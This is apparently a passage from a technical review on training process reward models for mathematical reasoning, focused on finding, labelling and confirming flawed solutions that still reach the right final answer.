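The rule doesn't depend on the final answer, so it can select flawed right-answer solutions. But it selects cases near the PRM's decision boundary, which makes it poorly suited to exploit mining, which targets errors that the PRM accepts with confidence. If the PRM gives every step of a flawed solution a score near 1 and the heads agree, the solution never reaches the judge. The heads may well agree on a mistake, because they share a language model and learn from the same labels.

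A small random sample of the confident cases could fill this gap. Lightman and colleagues did something similar when they reserved 20% of one training set for solutions chosen without regard to the final answer. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, the PRM was confident about 498,733 solutions. Checking a random 5% of them would have added about 25,000 judge calls, an increase of roughly 4%, and would have shown how many confident mistakes the rule was missing.

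### Making errors by editing correct steps

Developers can insert errors into sound solutions instead of searching for flawed ones. They then know in advance where each error is, provided the edit made that step invalid.

In Adversarially Trained PRMs, Juneja and colleagues train a generator to alter steps from the worked solutions in MATH. The generator receives a reward for errors that the PRM accepts and a penalty for steps that are still correct. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B and take turns training, five updates at a time. Half of the PRM's training examples are original textbook steps. The other half are errors from current and past versions of the generator, so the PRM can still detect older errors.

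One example shows how the generator's errors change during training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double, and if it is even, all even faces halve. The problem asks for the probability of a 2 on the second roll. Early on, the generator miscounts the odd faces. Later it misreads the rule and doubles every face. By the end, it correctly finds a probability of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but takes their plain average, 1/4. The correct answer is the weighted average, 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

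#### Does the comparison mislabel valid steps?

The automatic comparison with the textbook step first checks that the edit is similar to the original in length, wording and meaning, but not a copy. It then checks for different algebra or numerical values, illegal operations such as division by zero, theorems applied outside their conditions, and inconsistent units or symbols.

A valid alternative step could fail such a comparison. Suppose the textbook step for the die problem calculates the probability of an odd first roll, 2/6, and the edit calculates the probability of an even one, 4/6. The steps have similar wording and different numbers, but both are correct. If the comparison labels the second an error, the PRM learns to reject a valid step, and the generator is rewarded whenever the PRM correctly accepts it. Over many rounds, the generator could learn to produce such steps instead of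 real errors.

Requiring close resemblance should exclude most alternative methods, but not small changes like this one. Juneja and colleagues don't report how often the comparison agrees with human judgment. On a subset of PRM800K, their PRM agreed with human step labels better than the models it was compared with, which suggests that mislabelling did not cancel the benefit.

The opposite error, counting a flawed step as correct, matters more for right-answer solutions. If an edit removes a justification but leaves the equation unchanged, the algebra and numbers still match the textbook, so the comparison may count the step as correct. The generator would then be penalised for making the kind of flaw that leaves the final answer right.

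This could explain a weakness that Juneja and colleagues describe. In one case, the problem was to decide whether an inequality holds for all positive a, b and c that add up to 3. The solution applied Jensen's inequality, a theorem about curved functions, to a function that curves the required way only up to √3. The inequality is true, so the solution reached the right conclusion by an invalid argument, and the PRM accepted it. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator is too small to produce errors of this type. The comparison may also have made it less likely to produce them.

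#### What the reported gains measure

Juneja and colleagues report that their PRM raised solvers' accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest rival PRM, across five benchmarks and four solver models. They report a 5.3-point gain on JEEBench, whose problems differ from the training data. Their scores for each benchmark give smaller gains, about 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. The largest average gain by those scores is about 5.2 points, on OlympiadBench.

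All of these figures count right final answers, including any that solvers reached by flawed reasoning.

The paper gives one example of its PRM catching a flaw behind a supposedly right answer, but the example is weak evidence that the PRM detects flawed right-answer solutions. The problem is to evaluate (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. The solution cancels x − 1 and gets 5, and the PRM rejects the cancellation because it divides by zero. The expression has no value at x = 1, so 5 is wrong for the problem as printed. If the intended problem is the limit as x approaches 1, then 5 is right and the cancellation is a standard step.

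### Do edited errors resemble real ones?

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had less success with edits. They were building a PRM for subjects from law to biology, and already had 47,163 solutions in which a judge model had found an error. To get more negatives, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite a step in sound solutions. Each prompt offered two error types drawn at random from five, such as a false assumption or a contradiction of an earlier step. This produced 73,829 incorrect steps, more than the original data contained, but adding them to the training data brought no significant improvement. However, they mention some benefit in subjects far from mathematics in a note to one chart.

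Several differences could explain why Juneja and colleagues had better results. Their generator learned which errors the PRM missed, while Zeng and colleagues used fixed instructions without this feedback. Zeng and colleagues also added their edits to a large set of errors that models had made unprompted, so there was less left to learn from the edits. Both teams measured success mainly by final answers. Zeng and colleagues told the editing model to make errors that significantly harm correctness, which probably steered it away from errors that leave the answer right.

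Edited errors can also differ from real ones in style. In Juneja and colleagues' training data, the correct steps come from textbooks and the incorrect ones from a language model, so the PRM could partly learn to tell the two kinds of writing apart. That wouldn't help it judge solutions from a solver model, which writes all the steps, so the gains in accuracy suggest the PRM learned more than this.

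Chen and colleagues reduce the difference by editing steps that models wrote. They first trained their generator on pairs of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K, so it learned partly from real mistakes. Training against this generator raised their critic's average accuracy on steps from ProcessBench, whose errors models made unprompted, from 70.8% to 77.7%. So edited errors can help a model learn to detect real ones. The match is still imperfect. ActPRM beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 1.5 points on ProcessBench but only tied with it on PRMBench, whose errors come from edits to correct steps.

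#### Edits that keep the final answer right

An edit can preserve the answer if it changes the reason for a step but not its result. In the die problem, the plain average gives the wrong answer because odd and even first rolls have different probabilities. On a die with three odd and three even faces, the plain and weighted averages are equal, so a step that averages the two probabilities "because there are two cases" is invalid but gives the correct result. An editor could also replace the proof of a pattern with a claim based on two examples, or remove the check that a divisor isn't zero.

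The error in a chosen solution must be of a kind that often leads to right answers when a model makes it and continues from there. Altering a number in one step of a textbook solution and leaving the rest in place isn't enough. The text still ends with the right answer, but the later steps no longer follow from the altered one. A PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so the correct ending doesn't affect the altered step's score.

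Chen and colleagues' procedure may already produce errors like this, but its test discards any edit from which a completion still reaches the right answer. The share of edits that passed was 21.5% at first and 33.6% after training. The discarded edits include both harmless rewrites and real errors from which a model can still reach the right answer. A judge model could try to separate the two, but the final answer would no longer help it identify the invalid steps.

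## How can an invalid step be confirmed when the final answer is right?

When the final answer is right, developers have to check the individual steps. They can use Monte Carlo completions, expert annotators, judge models or formal proof tools. Monte Carlo labels are common in PRM training but are the least suitable for this task.

### Monte Carlo labels

Striking the sixes out of 16/64 gives 1/4, the correct value, so completions from that step still reach the right answer. If a pipeline runs eight completions and all succeed, the invalid step gets the highest possible label, 1. A wrong-answer filter would have left this solution out of the training data, but Monte Carlo labelling includes it as a positive example, which trains the PRM to accept digit striking.

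A stricter rule for counting a step as correct doesn't help. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team varied how many of the eight completions had to succeed before a step counted as correct. The F1 score on ProcessBench, which balances accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, was 40.2 when one success was enough and 29.5 under the strictest rule.

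| Chance that a completion succeeds | Chance of a "correct" label if one success is enough | Chance of a "correct" label if all eight must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 94% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The loose rule accepts most invalid steps from which the model has even a modest chance of reaching the right answer. The strict rule catches those, but it also rejects more than half of valid steps whose completions succeed 90% of the time. The 16/64 step belongs in the last row, so it passes under both rules. Running more completions would make the estimates less noisy, but as the Qwen team points out, some completions would still reach the right answer by flawed reasoning.

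Better completion models could make the labels worse. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length checked a recent step about 19 times per solution and a finished answer about six times. When they corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right and more likely to feed into the correct final answer. Such a model might continue from "13/39 = 1/9" and then correct it to 1/3. The completion would succeed, and the invalid step would get the credit. Even errors that normally lead to wrong answers could therefore get positive labels, though this is an inference, because *ReasoningFlow* didn't test Monte Carlo labels.

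### Consensus filtering

The Qwen team cleaned up its Monte Carlo labels by keeping only the solutions for which the labels and a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed on where the error was.

| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Both, where they agree | about 350,000 | 46.3 | 65.7% |

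The filter dropped about 510,000 solutions. The Qwen team reports 40% as the share kept, but Duan and colleagues give it as the share discarded, which would mean the filter dropped only 344,000.

The PRM trained with consensus filtering did as well as the one trained on judge labels alone, using less than half the data. On a larger set of 3 million examples, the filter kept 1.5 million and raised the F1 score from 40.2 to 66.5. But the Qwen team doesn't report what happened to solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

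The filter probably discards many of the negatives that the wrong-answer filter also misses, because one successful completion from an invalid step is enough to contradict a judge that correctly flagged the step. The filter can still keep such a negative if all eight completions fail. This happens 43% of the time when each completion has a 10% chance of success, but only 0.4% of the time when the chance is 50%. So the more often an error leads to a right answer, the more likely the filter is to drop it.

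Flaws that the judge misses do more harm, because the filter keeps those invalid steps with positive labels. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located only 36.6% of first errors. On problems that hard, the filter could easily keep more flawed solutions with right answers than it drops.

### Expert annotators

Human labels don't depend on what happens after a step, but annotators often disagree. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three to five experts read each solution and required three matching verdicts. The table gives the share of labelled solutions on which the first three experts agreed and the share that needed all five.

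| Problem set | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: five needed | Sound: first three agreed | Sound: five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

These figures overstate agreement because they leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded. If those count as disagreements, the first three experts agreed on about 46% of all the solutions they read. The discarded solutions also took up expert time. If nearly all of them went to five experts, ProcessBench needed between five and six expert readings for every label it kept.

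The experts found the work hard even though they didn't have to solve the problems. When they weren't sure of the correct approach, they labeled more slowly and less accurately. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions, but told them to check the model's own steps one by one. Reference solutions probably help most when the model's final answer is right, because they show which conditions need checking.

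Harder problems take much longer to check. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. The annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, worked from the official solutions. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. Checking all 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, checking the 23,000 solutions needed to find 10,000 negatives on Omni-MATH would take over 57,000 hours.

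Checking took more work partly because the standard was strict. A step counted as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without properly justifying it. Many flaws behind right answers are missing justifications, which a faster check for false statements alone would miss.

### Judge models

Judge models are much cheaper, but their accuracy has varied widely. When Zheng and colleagues tested models on ProcessBench in 2024, GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 61.9, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had 87.9. With a difference that large, the choice of judge can determine whether the labels are usable.

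Wang and colleagues ran a test closer to exploit mining. They built a set of 453 items from solutions that reward models had selected with a sample size of 256, and asked judges to identify flawed reasoning behind right answers. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct all did poorly. The reward models had already screened these solutions, so the remaining flaws were probably harder to detect than those in random samples. The judges may also have done worse because they were told to output only "True" or "False" and to disregard minor errors.

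The more recent *Hard2Verify* reports two different averages, each combining a judge's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on incorrect steps. Readers can calculate the separate accuracies from these averages.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95% | 67% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
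| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |

All of these judges accept most correct steps, and they differ mainly in how many errors they catch. Pandit and colleagues found that the weakest ones marked nearly every step as correct. A judge like that adds few correct steps mislabeled as errors to the training data, but it also adds few real errors. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

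PRMs did worse than the best judges. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at locating first errors on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, so a developer can't rely on an existing PRM to confirm flaws on problems at the level of Hard2Verify's.

Judges miss some errors that often leave the final answer right. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a proof by cases that left out one of the cases.

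#### Getting more from a judge

How developers use a judge affects its accuracy. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step instead of just the location of the first error, GPT-5's F1 score for locating first errors rose from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Some weaker judges got worse, including Seed-OSS-36B, which fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

Longer reasoning also raised gpt-oss-120B's F1 score on individual steps, from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. But a majority vote over up to 16 short judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful improvement. Repeating a check adds little if the judge misses a flaw for the same reason each time.

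A judge can also share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the solution, a risk that *Right Is Not Enough* raises. On *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. However, GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been subtler. Using a judge from another company is sensible, but it may not solve the problem.

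Judges can also be too harsh. *LUCID* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini, used as a step judge, under-rated most kinds of step. The largest bias, 43.9 percentage points, was on steps that restated earlier results in the last fifth of a solution. *LUCID* suggests that the judge may penalise these steps for repetition or for depending on earlier work. If a judge flags only the closing restatement in a solution with the right answer, that is weak evidence of a flaw, and developers should check the solution again before using it as a negative.

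#### Does a right answer make a judge lenient?

The judge models in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* mostly responded to whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and a flawed solution with a right answer can easily pass that check.

People may have the same bias. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants looked for errors in models' explanations of moral judgments. They reported more errors when the final verdict was wrong, even in explanations that had none. They were also worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented facts. The study didn't involve mathematics or expert readers, but flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer often omits a justification.

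An experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows how much a judge model's instructions can matter. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label solutions to multiple-choice questions, giving it the reference answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the judge on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had failed. When they removed the reference answer and the definitions, agreement fell to 7% for passed solutions and 62% for failed ones.

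Without this help, the judge must have rejected nearly all the sound solutions in the first group. When provided, the reference answer may have led the judge to accept them. If so, it could also lead the judge to accept a flawed solution with a right answer. But the experiment can't show this, because Zeng and colleagues removed the definitions at the same time and didn't report results separately for right and wrong answers. The sample was also small, with 30 solutions in the first group and 60 in the second.

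The evidence for leniency is therefore suggestive but indirect. A direct test would give a judge the same invalid step in two solutions, one that ends in a right answer and one that doesn't. Until then, developers could withhold the reference answer and cut off the last step, although a strong judge may still work out the answer. Pandit and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing 78.5% of their samples from open-ended problems, such as proofs. Developers can't do the same for right-answer solutions, which by definition have an answer to match.

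#### How many of a judge's objections are correct?

A judge's objections are less reliable where flaws are rare, because even a small false-alarm rate then produces many mistakes. Suppose a share f of right-answer solutions are flawed, the judge detects a share d of these, and it wrongly objects to a share a of the sound ones. The share of its objections that are correct, called its precision, is

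f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a).

The table applies this formula to o1-mini's accuracies on ProcessBench and the process error rates there.

| Problem set | Flawed share (f) | Detected (d) | False alarms (a) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 88.9% | 2.1% | 61% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 83.5% | 4.9% | 80% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 80.2% | 4.4% | 90% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 74.8% | 8.3% | 91% |

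o1-mini is more accurate on GSM8K than on Omni-MATH, but about 40% of its objections on GSM8K would be wrong, compared with about 9% on Omni-MATH. For GPT-4o, 78% would be wrong on GSM8K and 41% on Omni-MATH. Using these objections directly as negative examples would train the PRM to reject many valid steps.

These estimates use detection rates for all flawed solutions, most of which have wrong answers. If o1-mini detected flaws only half as often when the answer was right, its precision would fall to 43% on GSM8K and 83% on Omni-MATH.

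ProcessBench gives credit only for locating an error at the exact step, so o1-mini may have objected at the wrong step to some of the flawed solutions that the table counts as accepted. If it did so for all of them, 93% of its objections on Omni-MATH would still be to flawed solutions, but only 69% would identify the right step. The 69% figure matters more for training a PRM because the negative label applies to a particular step.

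Precision also falls as the model writing the solutions improves. If only 10% of the model's right answers on Omni-MATH were flawed, the same judge would have a precision of 50%. A developer who reuses a judge with a newer model should therefore measure the judge's precision again.

If an expert or a stronger judge rechecks only the objections, and 61% of them are correct, confirming 10,000 negatives would take about 16,500 second checks.

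### Formal proof tools

A formal proof tool can check a step without a reference answer or an expert's judgment. In FoVer, the method from *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its solution in formal notation, and the tool tests whether each step follows from the facts it uses. FoVer needs no human labels or completions.

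In the paper's small example, the premises are that A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. The model must decide whether C follows, and it answers yes.

1. The model uses A and "A implies B" to conclude B.
2. It uses B and "A implies B" to conclude C.

In one solution, the final answer is right, but step 2 concludes C by citing the wrong premise instead of "B implies C". A filter that selects only solutions with wrong answers would miss this error. To test the step, the logic solver Z3 looks for a case in which the cited facts are true and the conclusion is false. It finds one, with B true and C false, so the step gets a negative label.

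Kamoi and colleagues used the method to label 40,000 steps, half of them incorrect. Half of the steps came from logic problems that Z3 can check, and the rest came from word problems at about the level of GSM8K. They checked the word problems with Isabelle, a proof assistant, using the facts in each problem as premises and a proposed final answer as the statement to prove. The language model wrote the proof.

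Training on the formal data also improved how PRMs scored steps in ordinary written mathematics. Kamoi and colleagues used steps from ProcessBench to measure how often a PRM scores a correct step above an incorrect one. This figure rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model, compared with the same models before training. The figures combine steps from right-answer and wrong-answer solutions.

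Coverage is the main limitation. Kamoi and colleagues chose easy word problems to keep the checking simple, but flawed solutions with right answers are much more common on olympiad problems. FoVer also labels solutions that a model writes in formal notation, while a mining loop collects solutions written in ordinary language. Labeling those would first require translating them, and Wang and colleagues describe translating mathematics into formal systems as a significant challenge.

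Translating a step for a proof tool can also remove the flaw. If a model gets 16/64 = 1/4 by striking out the sixes, a translation that keeps only the equation omits the invalid reasoning. A proof tool that can do arithmetic would then accept the step, because the equation is true.

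## Does training on these solutions improve a reward model?

Once developers have confirmed that a solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, they can add it to a PRM's training data as a negative example. There is little direct evidence on whether this helps. The closest experiments either relabel a fixed set of solutions or train something other than a PRM.

### Changing only the labels

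The nearest thing to a controlled test dates from 2023. Lightman and colleagues had a small model write between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem, then trained three reward models on the same solutions with different labels:

- a PRM, with step labels from their large PRM up to the first error;
- an outcome reward model, with each whole solution labelled correct only if the large PRM accepted every step;
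- an outcome reward model, with each whole solution labelled by checking its final answer.

Each reward model then picked one solution from 500 candidates per problem. The small PRM did best at every training set size. Of the two outcome models, the one trained on the large PRM's labels did noticeably better. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to better labels for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A final-answer check labels all such solutions correct, while the large PRM labels at least some of them incorrect.

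The test measured only whether final answers were right, so rejecting flawed solutions with right answers did not raise the better model's score. If the explanation is correct, learning that certain steps are invalid must also have helped the model reject solutions with wrong answers.

But the large PRM's labels also differ from the final-answer labels on other solutions. The PRM would have accepted some solutions with wrong answers and rejected some sound ones, and Lightman and colleagues don't report how many labels changed in each direction. The PRM's verdicts may also be easier for a small model to learn than the results of an answer check. Lightman and colleagues add that MATH arguably exaggerates the weakness of final-answer labels, so the gain could be smaller in other domains.

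The experiment's baseline also differs from that of a mining loop. Final-answer labels put flawed right-answer solutions into the training data as positives, whereas a wrong-answer filter leaves them out. Some or all of the gain could come from no longer treating these solutions as positives, which the filter already ensures.

Whole-solution labels are also imprecise. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked the steps in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. A PRM trained on the location of the first error might therefore learn more from a flawed right-answer solution than Lightman and colleagues' outcome models could.

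### A judge trained only on right answers

Ding and colleagues trained their small judge model only on solutions that reached the right answer, some through flawed reasoning and some through sound. The judge received +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. If it correctly called a solution flawed but placed the first error at the wrong step, it lost a fraction of a point. For example, if the first error in a ten-step solution is at step 6 and the judge names step 4, the reward is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

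The trained judge did much better than the model it started from. It also beat Qwen3-32B, the larger model that had labelled its training data, both on ProcessBench and on a test made only of ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer.

About three quarters of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench have wrong answers, so the judge may have learned to find errors of a kind it never saw in training. A wrong-answer filter relies on the opposite transfer, from solutions with wrong answers to flawed solutions with right ones. However, the original model was too critical, so some of the gain may come from accepting more sound solutions. Ding and colleagues also didn't train a second judge on wrong-answer solutions, so their results don't show which kind of training data works better.

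Other recent experiments change how a solver model learns. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) rewarded a solver for its individual steps, using only right-answer solutions in one run and only wrong-answer solutions in another. The right-answer run did better on AIME 2024, and the wrong-answer run did better on AIME 2025. The paper attributes this to the base model's lower accuracy on the 2025 problems.

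Mang and colleagues rewarded a solver according to a grading rubric for each problem, which penalised flawed reasoning even when the answer was right. On AIME 2024, this solver produced at least one sound solution in 1,024 samples for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for a solver trained on final answers alone. The share of problems with a right answer but no sound solution was 21.3%, compared with 31.2%. Among only the problems with a right answer, 25% had no sound solution, compared with 54%. Detecting these flaws is useful for training solvers, but the result doesn't show that training a PRM on flawed solutions makes it better at detecting the flaws.

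### Different tests rank the labels differently

The Qwen team's comparison of label sources, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, gives opposite rankings on two tests:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

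The first two rows use the same solutions, so only the labels differ. Changing from Monte Carlo to judge labels turns some invalid steps in solutions with right answers from positives into negatives, as in Lightman and colleagues' experiment. The share of first errors that the PRM located roughly doubled on the two olympiad-level sets, from 12.7% to 24.7% on OlympiadBench and from 12.1% to 22.3% on Omni-MATH. Solutions that reach right answers through flawed reasoning are most common on such problems, so the gain is consistent with the relabeled steps having helped. But the share fell from 62.3% to 44.0% on GSM8K. The judge also corrected Monte Carlo labels that had marked valid steps as incorrect, which could also explain some of the gain.

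The best-of-8 ranking is fragile. Training on Monte Carlo labels beats training on human labels by an average of 1.0 point over seven benchmarks, but most of that lead comes from Minerva Math, where the gap is 4.8 points. On the other six, it averages about 0.4 points. The order also reverses when solutions are ranked by their lowest step score instead of the product of their step scores, which puts human and judge labels 1.5 points ahead of Monte Carlo labels. Under either rule, none of these PRMs beats majority voting, which scores 66.2%.

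A paper from September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, finds a similar split with a newer design. Its PRM tracks the probability that the reasoning so far contains no unresolved error. At each step, it estimates a "break" probability α, that valid reasoning becomes invalid, and a "repair" probability β, that the step resolves an earlier error. If the probability of being valid was p before the step, it becomes

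p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β.

Suppose p is 0.9 and the next step is probably wrong, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. Then p drops to 0.19. If a later step corrects the mistake, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.7, p rises to about 0.75.

This design can learn from both step labels, which came from a fifth of PRM800K, and whole-solution labels, which came from a separate dataset. The table also includes two simpler models, one trained only on step labels and one that gives every step the label of the solution's final result.

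| Model | Labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | Steps | 69.1% | 56.6 |
| Outcome-supervised value model | Whole solutions | 73.9% | 37.6 |
| State propagation | Steps only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| State propagation | Whole solutions only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| State propagation | Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Removing the step labels from the new design barely affected best-of-N accuracy but lowered the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points. The paper concludes that step annotations remain important for detailed evaluation of reasoning. But removing the whole-solution labels also reduced the score by 7.5 points, so neither kind of label was enough alone.

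Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are a particular problem for this design. If a solution contains an unresolved error but has a "correct" label, the PRM can fit the label only by accepting the error or by predicting a repair that never happened. To reduce such cases, the researchers used a dataset that another reward model had filtered, and removed multiple-choice questions. They didn't test how much this filtering helped, or what would happen if they put the flawed solutions back with the errors labelled.

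### Why a better PRM can score lower in best-of-N

Best-of-N evaluation usually counts a selected solution as a success if its final answer is right. A PRM therefore gets no credit for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, and its score can drop if it selects a solution with a wrong answer instead.

Suppose a lenient PRM and a strict one each choose from sampled solutions to 100 problems. On 60 problems, both pick a sound solution. On another 20, the only right answers come from flawed reasoning, and the lenient PRM picks one of these flawed solutions on 16 problems, while the strict PRM does so on 4. The samples for the last 20 problems contain no right answers.

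| | Lenient PRM | Strict PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Picks with right answers | 76% | 64% |
| Picks that are sound | 60% | 60% |
| Process error rate among right-answer picks | 21% | 6% |

The lenient PRM scores 12 points higher on the standard measure, although both PRMs found the same number of sound solutions. The Qwen team cites this mismatch as one reason an effective PRM might do worse in best-of-N, and recommends also testing PRMs on individual steps.

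A strict PRM doesn't have to score lower in best-of-8, because on many problems it can choose a sound solution over a flawed one that reaches the right answer. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 67.6% in best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, higher on both tests than any model in their label comparison.

Human checks of the selected solutions, like those by Wang and colleagues, avoid the problem. The most useful figure is the share of all problems on which the PRM picks a sound solution. The process error rate among right-answer picks is a good addition, but it can mislead by itself because a PRM could lower it by failing on the hardest problems.

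Step-level tests also avoid it, provided they report results for right-answer solutions separately. In the MATH part of ProcessBench, only 94 of the 594 flawed solutions have right answers. If a PRM located the flaw in 20 percentage points more of those 94, its overall detection rate would rise by only 3.2 points. On Omni-MATH, the same improvement would add 6.8 points. Ding and colleagues' right-answer test is more sensitive, and reports both the share of flawed solutions the model detects and the share of its flags that are correct. It doesn't show which solutions a PRM would select from a large pool.

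### Risks of adding these negatives

#### Rejecting terse but valid steps

A solution that goes straight from 2x + 6 = 10 to x = 2 skips some working but contains no mistake. A judge model that flags such steps as errors would create false negatives, and the PRM would learn to reject concise solutions. Ding and colleagues found that several models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, caught many flawed solutions but also flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

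A PRM that penalises false statements but not missing ones could encourage a solver to skip steps it is not confident about. When Ding and colleagues rewarded a solver for the proportion of its steps that came before the first detected error, it learned to write only the steps it was confident about, and early gains stalled.

Developers could label doubtful cases separately. Lightman and colleagues let labellers mark a step as neutral if it was subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion, so they could decide later how to count it. Treating neutral steps as negative instead of positive changed their large PRM's best-of-1,860 accuracy by less than one percentage point. A similar label for missing explanations would let developers test a strict and a lenient PRM on the same data.

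#### Associating hard problems with errors

About half of the flawed right-answer solutions in ProcessBench come from Omni-MATH, its hardest set. If most new negatives come from hard problems and most positives from easy ones, a PRM could learn to give low scores to any solution to a hard problem.

One of the Qwen team's PRMs shows what this failure might look like. After training on Monte Carlo labels, it accepted 91.2% of sound solutions on GSM8K but only 41.3% on OlympiadBench and 54.4% on Omni-MATH, likely because completions on hard problems often fail even from a valid step, which then gets a negative label. When trained instead on judge labels for the same solutions, the PRM accepted at least 94.8% of sound solutions on every set, so the low rates probably came from the labels rather than the problems. Pairing each flawed solution with a sound one to the same problem would be a sensible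 precaution, because difficulty alone could not separate the two.

#### Distrusting unusual methods

Many flawed solutions that reach the right answer contain a guess or a sudden jump, but so do some valid ones. In one example from Lightman and colleagues, a model has to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. It tries 3, which fails, and then 5, which works because 25 − 23 = 2. The guess is legitimate because the model checks it, and the large PRM accepted the solution. A PRM trained on many examples of lucky guesses might reject it.

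On another problem, the same model factors x⁴ + 4 into (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2) by recalling a little-known identity. Only 4.5% of its attempts succeeded, so a loop that concentrates on rarely solved problems would find solutions like this one as well as flawed ones. Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions from their labellers to avoid favouring one method. Developers who give labellers worked solutions to help them catch missing conditions should make clear that a different method can be valid.

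Solutions that correct their own mistakes need similar care, because the original error can still serve as a negative example but the later correction shouldn't. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tested removing the repair probability, so that the PRM could never treat an error as resolved, and performance fell on all four tests, by between 0.8 and 3.3 points.

### The missing ablation

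*MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical reasoning, offers a useful template for an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. It trained PRMs with the same base model, the same 6,870 questions and the same budget of 13,740 solutions, changing only one part of the data each time. Without any constructed negatives, the PRM accepted everything. The researchers treat that result as a basic check, since any classifier would fail without negatives. A more informative result came from removing the physicians' review of the labels, after which the PRM missed substantially more errors.

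A test for exploit mining should compare two PRMs that both have plenty of negatives and the same number of step labels. One would train only on high-scoring solutions with wrong answers. For the other, high-scoring solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning would replace, say, a third of those. Training another PRM with sound right-answer solutions in place of the flawed ones would show whether any gain came from the flaws or just from seeing more right answers.

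Two final datasets with equal numbers of labels can take different amounts of labelling work to produce. In the earlier example with 12-step solutions, finding a negative took 6 step labels in wrong-answer solutions, and 114 in right-answer solutions if one in ten was flawed. At those rates, 100,000 step labels would yield about 16,700 negatives from wrong-answer solutions or 880 from right-answer solutions. If half the right-answer solutions were flawed, they would yield about 5,600. The experiment should therefore also compare PRMs trained with equal labelling work, including the work of reading sound solutions.

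Each PRM would then choose solutions to new problems using best-of-N and step-level search, and experts would check the chosen solutions without knowing which PRM chose them. They would also check a sample of rejected solutions for terse steps and unusual methods that a PRM had wrongly penalised.

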